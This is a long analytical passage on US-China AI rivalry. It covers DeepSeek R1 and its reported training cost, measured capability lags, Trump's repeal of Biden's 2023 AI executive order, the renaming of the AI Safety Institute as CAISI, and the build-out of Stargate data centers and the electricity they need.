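Chinese companies are also racing one another, and Lin (2026) calls this domestic competition brutal in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are racing along "other axes of progress" because of both the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities. A company can want AGI and still spend most of its effort on cheaper models, because it can build and sell those this year.

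### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December, so DeepSeek was at most a few months behind on these tests. OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, o3, but had not yet released it.

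The training cost drew more attention than the scores. Newspapers and investors repeated that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American history, according to 80,000 Hours.

The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. The company used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, whose cost DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The figure is roughly the cost of repeating a training run once the engineers know exactly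 what to do. One can fairly compare it with the cost of the final training run of a similar American model, but not with a laboratory's annual budget.

In the July 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign laboratories to get the same result. He attributed half of this handicap to less efficient models and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. V3 and R1 showed that his engineers could reduce it. They trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's 2022 controls and that the Commerce Department barred from China in 2023.

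R1 was evidence that a private Chinese company pursuing AGI could come close to the American frontier, and that its founder saw chips as the main obstacle. American officials used R1 to support broader claims, but the State Council knew of R1 when it wrote AI Plus and still set targets for adoption rather than AGI.

### The gap in models and computing power

Researchers usually measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by the number of months since American models first reached the scores that Chinese models get now. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing office, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. It found the model roughly eight months behind and weaker than DeepSeek's own report had suggested, according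 to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. This is a reason for some caution about the scores DeepSeek published for R1.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about four months. This comparison would put an American open model in the trailing group and a closed Chinese model in the leading one, so it does not directly measure China's position, although people often read it that way because most leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights. The estimate is better evidence of how soon near-frontier abilities become available to everyone, which matters more to the contests over economic use and exports than to who builds AGI first.

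Other measures make the two countries look closer. According to The Next Web, Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in 2026, compared with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rated China and a group of advanced democracies as equal in AI models. These findings are compatible with a six-month lag, because several months of work can amount to only a few points when progress on a test is slow or the best models are close to full marks. A lag that size may well make no difference to an airline choosing a chatbot, but it could be decisive if the dominance doctrine is right.

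In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open models. The two chairmen wrote in the foreword that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model was comparable, in building complete cyberattacks, to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release "just five months earlier". Five months is a typical lag, so the example hardly shows that the lead has collapsed. But the capability had become more widely available, because Anthropic had restricted access to its model, while anyone could download Zhipu's and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

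Computing power is the clearest American advantage. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. China's supply also depends partly on foreign hardware that the United States tries to control. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their AI computing power through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, Hindustan Times reports.

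The US-China Commission attributed the gap in computing power mainly to export controls in its November 2026 report. It also found China behind in memory, chipmaking tools and the kind of software Nvidia supplies for programming its chips, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). These findings are about inputs, so they bear more on what Chinese laboratories could do next than on how good their current models are.

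Efficient engineering of the kind DeepSeek showed partly explains why the lag is so short despite the large difference in computing power. The House committees emphasized another explanation. They wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models, which they then used to train their own. This practice, known as distillation, lets a laboratory catch up cheaply, but it is much less useful for overtaking because it depends on someone else having built the better model first. If the committees are right that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, the short lag is weak evidence that China could reach AGI before the United States.

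Computing power would also matter more if AI began to do AI research, as advocates of the dominance doctrine expect. A laboratory needs chips to run each automated researcher and to test its ideas, so the country with 16 times as many chips could do far more of this work. On the doctrine's assumptions, China would therefore find it hardest to keep up at the most important stage. A large gain in efficiency could change that, and R1 showed that such gains can come from Chinese laboratories. In late November 2026, however, China seemed to be falling further behind. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase its lag to as much as nine months.

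### Where the Chinese state was competing

The claim that China is racing the United States is much stronger for the economic use of AI, AI exports and military power than for AGI. In each of these areas, the Chinese government has stated aims, and Chinese companies or forces are acting on them.

AI Plus is evidence that China was pursuing the economic use of AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes it and the 2017 plan as efforts to integrate AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and public services. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web. Goujon and colleagues rate China dominant in connected devices and ahead in energy, but they rate the advanced democracies dominant in cloud computing and digital applications. China is therefore stronger than the United States and its allies in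 AI that controls machines, but weaker in AI software that people use at a desk.

For their report on exports, the House committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as well as classified briefings. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), which summarizes the findings, reports that all three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text as Chinese ones. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, went to open models, most of them Chinese.

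That share does not represent the whole American market, because it leaves out people who open ChatGPT directly and companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. It therefore misses a great deal of the use of both American and Chinese models. It shows that Chinese models are popular with customers who can easily switch. They also appear to be popular on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, according to Luong.

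The committees called the release of open models a deliberate state strategy to create dependence. The State Council has asked for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and state investment funds help to cover the developers' losses. But a laboratory short of money and chips also has its own reason to give models away, because outsiders who adopt and improve them give it a wider reach than it could afford on its own. Both motives can be real, and neither requires a company to reach AGI first. A model six months behind the best can sell very well if it costs a thirtieth as much.

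The Commission reported in 2026 that China's armed forces were trying to get around export controls to obtain Nvidia chips. They wanted the chips for "intelligentised warfare", their term for putting AI into weapons, command systems and logistics, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). This is direct evidence that part of the Chinese state wants more computing power than it can buy legally. But these are uses of present-day AI, and an army would want better targeting and logistics whether or not its government believed in AGI.

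### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument and the replies to it

American commentators often treat evidence from these other contests as evidence about the race to AGI. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, criticizes this habit in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She argues that people see China as catching up even while evaluations keep showing its models months behind, partly because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. A power station or a robot factory can give China an advantage without bringing it closer to AGI.

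Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that actors with ties to the United States created most of the narrative of a race to AGI, without good evidence that China had entered one. However, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts as plausible that AI will at some point allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely.

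The American record fits his account. Technology executives sat on Schmidt's commission, and the US-China Commission called for a race without public evidence of a Chinese AGI program. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the advocates of the dominance doctrine. However, a survey that relies on published statements in English will include mostly Americans, so these quotations support his account less than they first appear to.

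Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reached a similar but more careful conclusion, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Their account of how the race narrative took hold in America cites a 2026 paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not a fully independent check on his history. Because they say "yet", their conclusion also does not rule out the replies.

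One reply is that a secret program would leave little public trace. The United States hid the Manhattan Project from most of its own officials, and nobody could have found it by reading published plans. The absence of AGI from AI Plus therefore does not prove that China has no such program. But a project to overtake the American laboratories would need many advanced chips, and Alibaba and Tencent say they do not have enough. The government could hide a research group fairly easily, but it would have more trouble hiding the computing power for a frontier model, or taking it from the best-known companies without anyone noticing.

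Others point out that a company's aim can become a state aim. The House committees describe state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power behind the leading developers, and their chairmen wrote that those developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The government could use these ties to turn a private AGI effort into a national one faster than it could build its own laboratory. But the ties can also pull companies that want AGI toward work on the factories and public services that officials care about, and evidence of state influence does not show which is happening.

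A third reply is that policy may have changed since the State Council wrote its 2017 plan, more than five years before ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to rely on the plan for the government's present intentions. AI Plus is much better evidence because it came after ChatGPT, R1 and the American talk of a race. Chan testified eight months after AI Plus that AGI was not the policymakers' goal. All of this evidence concerns published policy, and it could go out of date quickly if Chinese leaders came to see the newest American models as a military threat.

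Helberg's claim that China was racing toward AGI was therefore true of some Chinese companies in 2024, but unsupported for the Chinese state, both then and through 2026. If the government decided to race, it could draw on laboratories that already aim to build AGI and are about half a year behind the American frontier, but it would have to get them many more chips.

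## The repeal of the 2023 executive order

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. A week later his AI adviser cited Chinese competition to justify the decision. But Trump had promised the repeal in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed the order and before any Chinese model had alarmed Washington. His complaint then was about speech. At a rally in Iowa, he said he would cancel the order on his first day and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (Lovelace, 2024).

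### A promise, a list and a new order

The Republican Party (2024) put the pledge to repeal Biden's order in its platform on 8 July. In a two-sentence passage on AI, the party called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. GZERO Media pointed out that the party did not explain how the order did harm. The passage also did not mention China, although in the trade chapter the party promised to revoke China's favorable tariff status, phase out imports of essential goods from China and stop it from buying American real estate.

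Trump carried out the promise in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order is 59th on the list. Trump justified the revocations as a whole by attacking diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but he gave no reason specific to AI and did not mention China.

Trump did not revoke everything Biden had done on AI. His list of revoked orders omits the AI infrastructure order Biden had signed the week before, although it includes an order signed two days after that one. It also omits the October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, but Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The omissions may partly reflect haste, but they suggest that Trump objected to the safety order in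 particular.

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed a new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its operative sections treat the 2023 order as already revoked. Summaries often merge the revocation with the new order. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued the same day, also does this when it says that "today's" order revoked Biden's.

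On 20 January Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, but the actions agencies had already taken under it generally stayed in place until someone changed them. In a second order, on 23 January, he directed three advisers to review all of those actions and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Until the agencies finished, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed. Trump also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

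### "Dominance" and "ideological bias"

Neither China nor any other foreign country appears in the January 2025 order. Two complaints or ambitions recur in the texts around the repeal, and their distribution is informative:

| Text | Names China? | "Dominance" in AI | Complaint about ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican Party platform, passage on AI, July 2024 | No | Absent | "Radical Leftwing ideas" |
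| Revocation order, 20 January 2025 | No | Absent | General attack on diversity programs, not tied to AI |
| January 2025 order | No | Once, as the goal of policy | Once, "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" |
| White House fact sheet, 23 January 2025 | No | Three times | Once, in the same words as the order |

Republicans criticized the 2023 executive order as ideological from the beginning. Dominance became a goal for AI only after Trump had revoked the order. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had used the word for energy.

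"Dominance" implies a rival, and in early 2025 most readers would have thought of China. But the problems Trump described were domestic. He wrote that the United States had to develop AI free from ideological bias to stay ahead, but he did not explain why an unbiased model would be harder for a competitor to match. He also wrote that existing policies acted as barriers to innovation, though Fortune (2025) noted that he did not say which policies he meant.

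The absence of China from these texts is not conclusive. Biden left it out of the 2023 order too, and presidents may avoid naming a rival for diplomatic reasons. But Republicans campaigned against China on trade in the same document where they promised the repeal, so they had little reason to hide a concern about Chinese AI if that was their motive. Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, was the candidate who connected AI with China that summer. GZERO Media reported that she told the Democratic convention she would make sure "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century".

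### How China entered the explanation

The Washington Examiner reported in 2024, before the repeal, that some critics of the 2023 order thought its strictness put American dominance over rivals such as China at risk. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected instead that Biden had claimed too much authority over AI without Congress and had spoiled the chance of bipartisan legislation, according to R Street's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*. Trump's campaign could have used the race argument, but the Republican platform did not include it.

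The race argument became more prominent after R1. The Washington Times (2025) discussed the new permissive policy alongside DeepSeek's release the day after the inauguration. On 27 January, as American technology shares fell, David Sacks, the venture capitalist advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order. He wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", adding "Obviously not" (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*).

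China had regulated its developers. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, answered Sacks by pointing to extensive safety rules that China had recently adopted. China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, before Biden signed his order, and they require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. These obligations differ from Biden's because Chinese regulators focus heavily on political content, but they are in some respects heavier.

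R1 is also a poor example of what the order prevented. The usual estimate of the computing used in training is six times the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens. For V3, the model underlying R1, DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 that triggered Biden's reporting duty, so an American start-up that trained the same model in the same way would not have had to report it.

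Trump was less alarmed than Sacks. He called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no. He expected AI to become cheaper and called that "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). Outside the government, Grant's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* presented the repeal as a way to beat China, a purpose Trump had not given when he signed it. Grant also described it, more accurately, as fulfilling a campaign pledge.

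Vice President JD Vance set out the new policy to foreign governments on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He wanted American AI to be the standard worldwide, free from ideological bias and "excessive regulation". Most of his examples of bad regulation were European, including the EU's rules on online content and privacy.

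CyberScoop's *Paris AI Summit* presented Vance's speech as putting innovation and competition with China ahead of safety. That is a fair reading, though Vance described the foreign threat as "authoritarian regimes." He accused them of stealing AI to strengthen their military intelligence. He also warned that countries buying cheap, subsidized surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which in context meant largely Chinese products, would be "chaining" themselves to an authoritarian master. This was mainly an argument about exports, and it gives little reason to end safety reporting at home. A foreign buyer worried about hidden flaws might even prefer a product whose maker had to disclose its test results.

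Vance also argued that established companies ask for safety regulation to keep out competitors. That would be a reason to oppose such rules whether or not China had an AI industry.

### What lapsed and what survived

The duty to report on models and computing clusters had taken effect only in part. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most capable models. In September it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) under which a company would have emailed the department every quarter if it planned a training run or computing cluster in the next six months that exceeded the 2023 order's thresholds. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

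The proposed reporting rule was still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and two months later Trump revoked the order behind it. Companies had answered a survey, but the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect. Commerce had relied on the Defense Production Act and on a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the act to the department. Trump left both in place on 20 January, so a later president could bring back the survey without asking Congress.

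The department's reasons for the rule partly overlapped with those behind Trump's policy. Commerce wrote that governments around the world were building AI into their defenses and that American defense manufacturers would have to do the same "to remain internationally competitive". It wanted the reports partly to see whether it should stimulate the development of particular models.

Companies' duty to share safety test results was part of the same reporting requirement, so it ended with the order. Voluntary sharing did not depend on that requirement and continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024 that let the AI Safety Institute examine their models before and after release, and in September 2025 both described continuing work with the institute's successor. The repeal mattered most for companies that did not volunteer, because the government could no longer count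 on them to report dangerous capabilities they preferred not to disclose.

In June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump ordered officials to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary arrangement for early access to the models this process identified. He ruled out using the order to require a license or approval before a model's release. Biden had required companies to provide information, whereas Trump asked for access to the models themselves but let companies refuse.

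The Trump administration revised the guidance to agencies but kept parts of it. The White House budget office had issued two memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. Fortune reported that the first required agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show the tools were not harming the public. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise both. In April 2025 it replaced them with memoranda that kept chief AI officers in the agencies and still required minimum practices, such as testing and monitoring, for "high-impact" uses. The new memoranda put more emphasis on rapid adoption and dropped much of the earlier language about discrimination.

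Regulations were harder to undo, because they rest on statutes as well as on a president's instructions, and an agency normally has to go through a new rulemaking to repeal them. Agencies had adopted some final rules that drew partly on the 2023 order, including one on transparency for algorithms in health software and one on exports of advanced chips. *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, published in the National Law Review by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth nine days after the revocation, said it was unclear whether the revocation affected these rules. Defense One (2024) had reported another such rule, on discrimination in health programs.

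The AI Safety Institute survived the repeal under a new name. The Commerce Department had created it in November 2023, just after Biden signed the order, but the order did not mention it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He kept voluntary testing for risks such as cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. His examples did not include models' ability to act autonomously, which Biden's October 2024 memorandum had included and which matters most to people worried about losing control of AI.

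Lutnick told the center to assess foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors in them, and to resist foreign regulation that he considered burdensome to American companies. Both tasks suited the new policy, and the first led to CAISI's later comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. Rivalry with China is much easier to see in this change than in the repeal. The rivalry gave the government a reason to keep a testing laboratory that Trump might otherwise have closed, and it shifted some of the laboratory's attention from what American models might do to how good Chinese models were.

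### The cost to developers

White House officials claimed in the January 2025 fact sheet that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. The best available figure for the direct burden is the Commerce Department's estimate that the proposed quarterly reports would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, the work of about two and a half full-time employees. The department expected between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, to exceed the thresholds. If 15 did, each would have spent about 330 hours a year on the reports.

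Even at $500 an hour, the total would be $2.5 million, less than a thousandth of one percent of what the four largest American cloud and technology companies were investing in 2025. The cost was mostly hypothetical because the quarterly duty never took effect. In September 2024 Commerce judged that "all or virtually all models in use" were below the computing threshold for reporting.

Commerce had an interest in keeping its estimate of the rule's cost low, and the estimate covers only paperwork. It leaves out the harm a company might suffer if its training plans leaked, though the department acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive. More companies would have crossed a fixed threshold as models grew, although Biden had told the department to keep the threshold up to date. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also disputed the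 use of computing power to decide who must report. Her objection had merit, since R1 soon showed how capable a model could be while staying far below the threshold. But this flaw made the rule weaker as a safety measure, not more burdensome, because some capable models would have escaped the reporting requirement.

A better argument for the repeal is that the 2023 order could have discouraged investment by leading developers to expect binding rules, though there is little sign that it did. The order itself cost almost nothing, but it set dozens of agencies to work on AI, and a developer could reasonably expect some of their reports and guidelines to become binding. Still, OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 while the order was in force. In Paris, three weeks after the repeal, Vance himself credited an "open regulatory environment" for unparalleled American investment in AI research. Most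 of that investment had been made or planned under Biden, so Vance's account is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that Biden had hamstrung the industry.

### Was China the cause?

Sacks gave China as a reason for the repeal a week after Trump carried it out, when he needed to explain a Chinese company's success and defend the recent decision. Republicans had not given that reason when they promised the repeal, nor had Trump when he carried it out. Because the explanation came only after the decision, it is weak evidence of what caused the repeal, even if Sacks sincerely believed it.

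Trump pledged to repeal the order thirteen months before DeepSeek released R1, which is evidence against R1 as a cause of the repeal. The timing is weaker evidence against a general concern about China as a cause, because that concern was common in both parties well before 2023 and some of the order's critics had already expressed it. Trump had also signed an order in 2019 on keeping American leadership in AI, so he already wanted it before R1.

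Trump would very probably have repealed the order even without the race argument. He had publicly promised to do so, he was revoking dozens of Biden's orders, and his supporters objected to this one as regulation and as left-wing politics. Concern about China did not necessarily lead to repeal, since Biden had shared it and kept the order, and Harris was campaigning on winning the same competition. The race argument may have had more influence on what came afterwards. It gave the administration a positive goal to replace the order, and a reason to keep testing models after "safety" was dropped from the name of the AI Safety Institute.

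## Stargate, data centers and the contest over electricity

Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, joined him at the White House. Their companies planned to invest $500 billion in American data centers, buildings full of computers that can use as much electricity as a city. Trump named China as a competitor and promised to use emergency powers to get the companies electricity. He had not made the race argument when he repealed Biden's order the day before. Workers had already begun clearing land for the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, almost eight months before the announcement.

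### Who promised the $500 billion

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. The partners did not say how much each shareholder would pay, and Trump pledged no federal money. Verdict, citing the Financial Times, reported that the funding details remained unclear and that the partners planned to bring in more investors.

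Son said at the event that he had promised Trump $100 billion in December 2024, that Trump had told him to "go for $200", and that he had now come back with $500 billion (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025). The figure seems to have come more from bargaining over a headline number than from adding up the cost of planned projects.

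Trump said "China is a competitor, and others are competitors", and that he wanted the technology in the United States. Later he described Stargate and other new investment as money that would normally have gone abroad, above all to China. That is very unlikely for Stargate, because Ellison had just said the first data centers were already under construction in Texas, and Biden's export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China.

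Ellison also told Trump that the project would be "impossible" without him, and Son said the partners would not have decided on it if Trump had lost the election. Trump's victory may explain why SoftBank promised so much, but planning for the Abilene site began before the election. Its developer, Crusoe, applied to Texas for permission to build a 360-megawatt power plant there five months before the announcement, and got it six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe ordered the first ten turbines in December 2024. Stargate evolved from a $100 billion supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning as early as March 2024, according to *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas*. In October 2024, also before the election, the investment firm Blackstone predicted $1 trillion of spending on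 American data centers within five years, as The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* (2025) reported.

### What existed by late 2026

Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings to OpenAI, with 618 megawatts of power for the computers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch estimated that the last two would start running around 1 November, bringing the total to 824 megawatts at a cost of $31.2 billion. With cooling and other equipment, the campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts, a little more than a large nuclear reactor produces. On 20 November Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" and said OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

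Even specialists have had trouble establishing how much capacity is running. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 0.6 gigawatts running, and five days later it cut the estimate to about 0.3 after reading a post by Oracle (Epoch AI, *Changelog*).

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites with a combined capacity of more than nine gigawatts planned by 2029. In August 2026 OpenAI leased another campus that would roughly double that capacity.

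| Site | Planned power | Main source | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | Nearly complete, November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | No power online in July 2026; new Nvidia equipment due within weeks in November |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Under construction, September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site, type unknown | No power online, July 2026 |
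| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Foundations, April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Foundations, April 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid | Some land cleared, April 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW for computers alone | New gas plants | Leased August 2026; first 0.8 GW due in 2028 |

Abilene's estimated cost is about 6 percent of the $500 billion, and less than a third of the $100 billion the partners said they would start deploying immediately. The partners have also spent money on unfinished sites. Epoch projects final costs of $53.0 billion in *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and $32.5 billion in *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Only one campus was running after 22 months, but most of the planned capacity is due in late 2028, so the program could still meet its four-year schedule.

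The joint venture announced at the White House did not build that campus. *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, an article in The Decoder, cites a report by The Information that the venture had hired no staff and was developing no data centers by February 2026. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centers, but lenders refused to back a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI then made separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank.

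In April 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of ten gigawatts of American capacity years early. Much of this was under contract but not yet built, including two gigawatts from Amazon, which had no part in the original announcement (The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*). OpenAI had also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to about two gigawatts. Financing and delays in getting power contributed to that decision, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft then took a neighboring 900-megawatt site, so there was still demand for computing power when OpenAI stepped back.

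Oracle said in November 2026 that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded, after it raised about $10 billion in stock and $10 billion in debt. Its funding also includes credit from suppliers. In Pike County, OpenAI is leasing a data center campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy. Nvidia, whose chips the campus is meant to hold, is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts and would reportedly cover a shortfall of up to $105 billion if SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

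### From the "compute gap" to the "electron gap"

OpenAI was already using the race argument to ask for government help with construction before Trump took office. On 13 November 2024, eight days after the election, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, described a "compute gap" between the United States and China, measured in chips, data and energy, in a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He said that the United States was ahead but that China was bringing enormous amounts of power online, and that the world would run on either "democratic AI" or "autocratic AI". He expected AI to need close to 50 gigawatts by 2030.

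According to the transcript, CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024), Lehane had five requests:

- special zones with faster permits for data centers
- a national network of new transmission lines
- government commitments to buy computing power in advance, which would reassure private investors
- an AI compact with allied countries
- a revival of nuclear power, drawing on the Navy's experience with reactors

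OpenAI needed all the domestic items for its own plans. The advance purchases would have helped most with its later financing problem, since a lender who distrusts OpenAI's finances might accept a contract backed by the Treasury. A company with no interest in geopolitics would have wanted much the same things, though this doesn't show that Lehane was wrong about China.

His estimate of the lead was also too imprecise to guide policy. In an interview with the Brunswick Social Value Review (2025), he put it at six months to three years. Six months is close to later measurements, but three years would have left time for the long safety pause that Aschenbrenner wanted a lead to allow.

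On 13 March 2025, OpenAI responded to the White House's request for ideas for an AI action plan. It now also cited the Chinese model R1 as evidence that the American lead was narrowing, and again asked for help with infrastructure. It also cited Chinese competition in asking for relief from state AI laws and a right to train models on copyrighted works, neither of which would have added any electricity. Anthropic's submission that month started from the same rivalry but asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, tighter chip controls and continued government testing of models.

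By the autumn, OpenAI had shifted its focus from computing power in general to electricity. In a letter of 27 October 2025 to Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, Lehane (2025) wrote of an "electron gap". He said China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. He wanted the United States to build 100 gigawatts a year.

His list was much longer than it had been the year before. He asked Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to transformers, AI servers and AI data centers. He also asked the government to give manufacturers grants, loans or loan guarantees. He wanted a national reserve of copper, aluminum and rare earths, faster permits under the clean air and water laws, and federal money for training workers. He asked regulators to let large users connect to the grid sooner if they agreed to use less power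 when supplies ran short.

Ten days after the letter, after OpenAI's finance chief mentioned a federal "backstop" for the company's borrowing, Sacks posted that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers and had used the letter to request help for American manufacturers. His account of the guarantees matches the letter, but the tax credit he had requested for data centers would still have been a subsidy to OpenAI and its partners.

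### How large the electricity gap is

Lehane's main numbers are sound. China's National Energy Administration reported the same 429 gigawatts of new capacity for 2024. The US Energy Information Administration counted just under 49 gigawatts of new American capacity, close to OpenAI's 51. As Lehane wrote, China's additions equaled more than a third of existing US capacity, which OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts at 1,251 gigawatts.

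He wrote that the United States "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%", right after giving China's share of global growth, which makes the 12 percent look like a share of global growth too. *Electrons Are Destiny* states outright that the American share of global electricity growth was 12 percent. This cannot be true of capacity, because China and the United States together added 480 gigawatts, and 51 is less than 11 percent of that even before counting any other country. The 12 percent does fit as a comparison with China, and OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* correctly gives the American increase as roughly one-eighth of China's.

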